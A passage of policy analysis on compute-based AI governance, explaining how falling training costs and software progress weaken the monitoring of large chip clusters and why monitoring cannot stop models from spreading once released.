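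Falling costs also weaken the monitoring. Scher's proposal would regulate clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a builder with slightly fewer could hardly break the ban in secret. If software progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, then after three years 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in 67 days, for about $70,000. The run would still need permission, but inspectors of large data centres wouldn't see it.

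Governments could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett acknowledges that this must eventually fail if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. The plan therefore includes limits on research. These may be harder to enforce than limits on chips, especially if AI systems can do the research themselves.

Monitoring training also comes too late once someone has released the model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, so people can copy them easily. Centralised monitoring can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but it becomes less effective as training costs fall, so governments would still need to use the delay to build defences.
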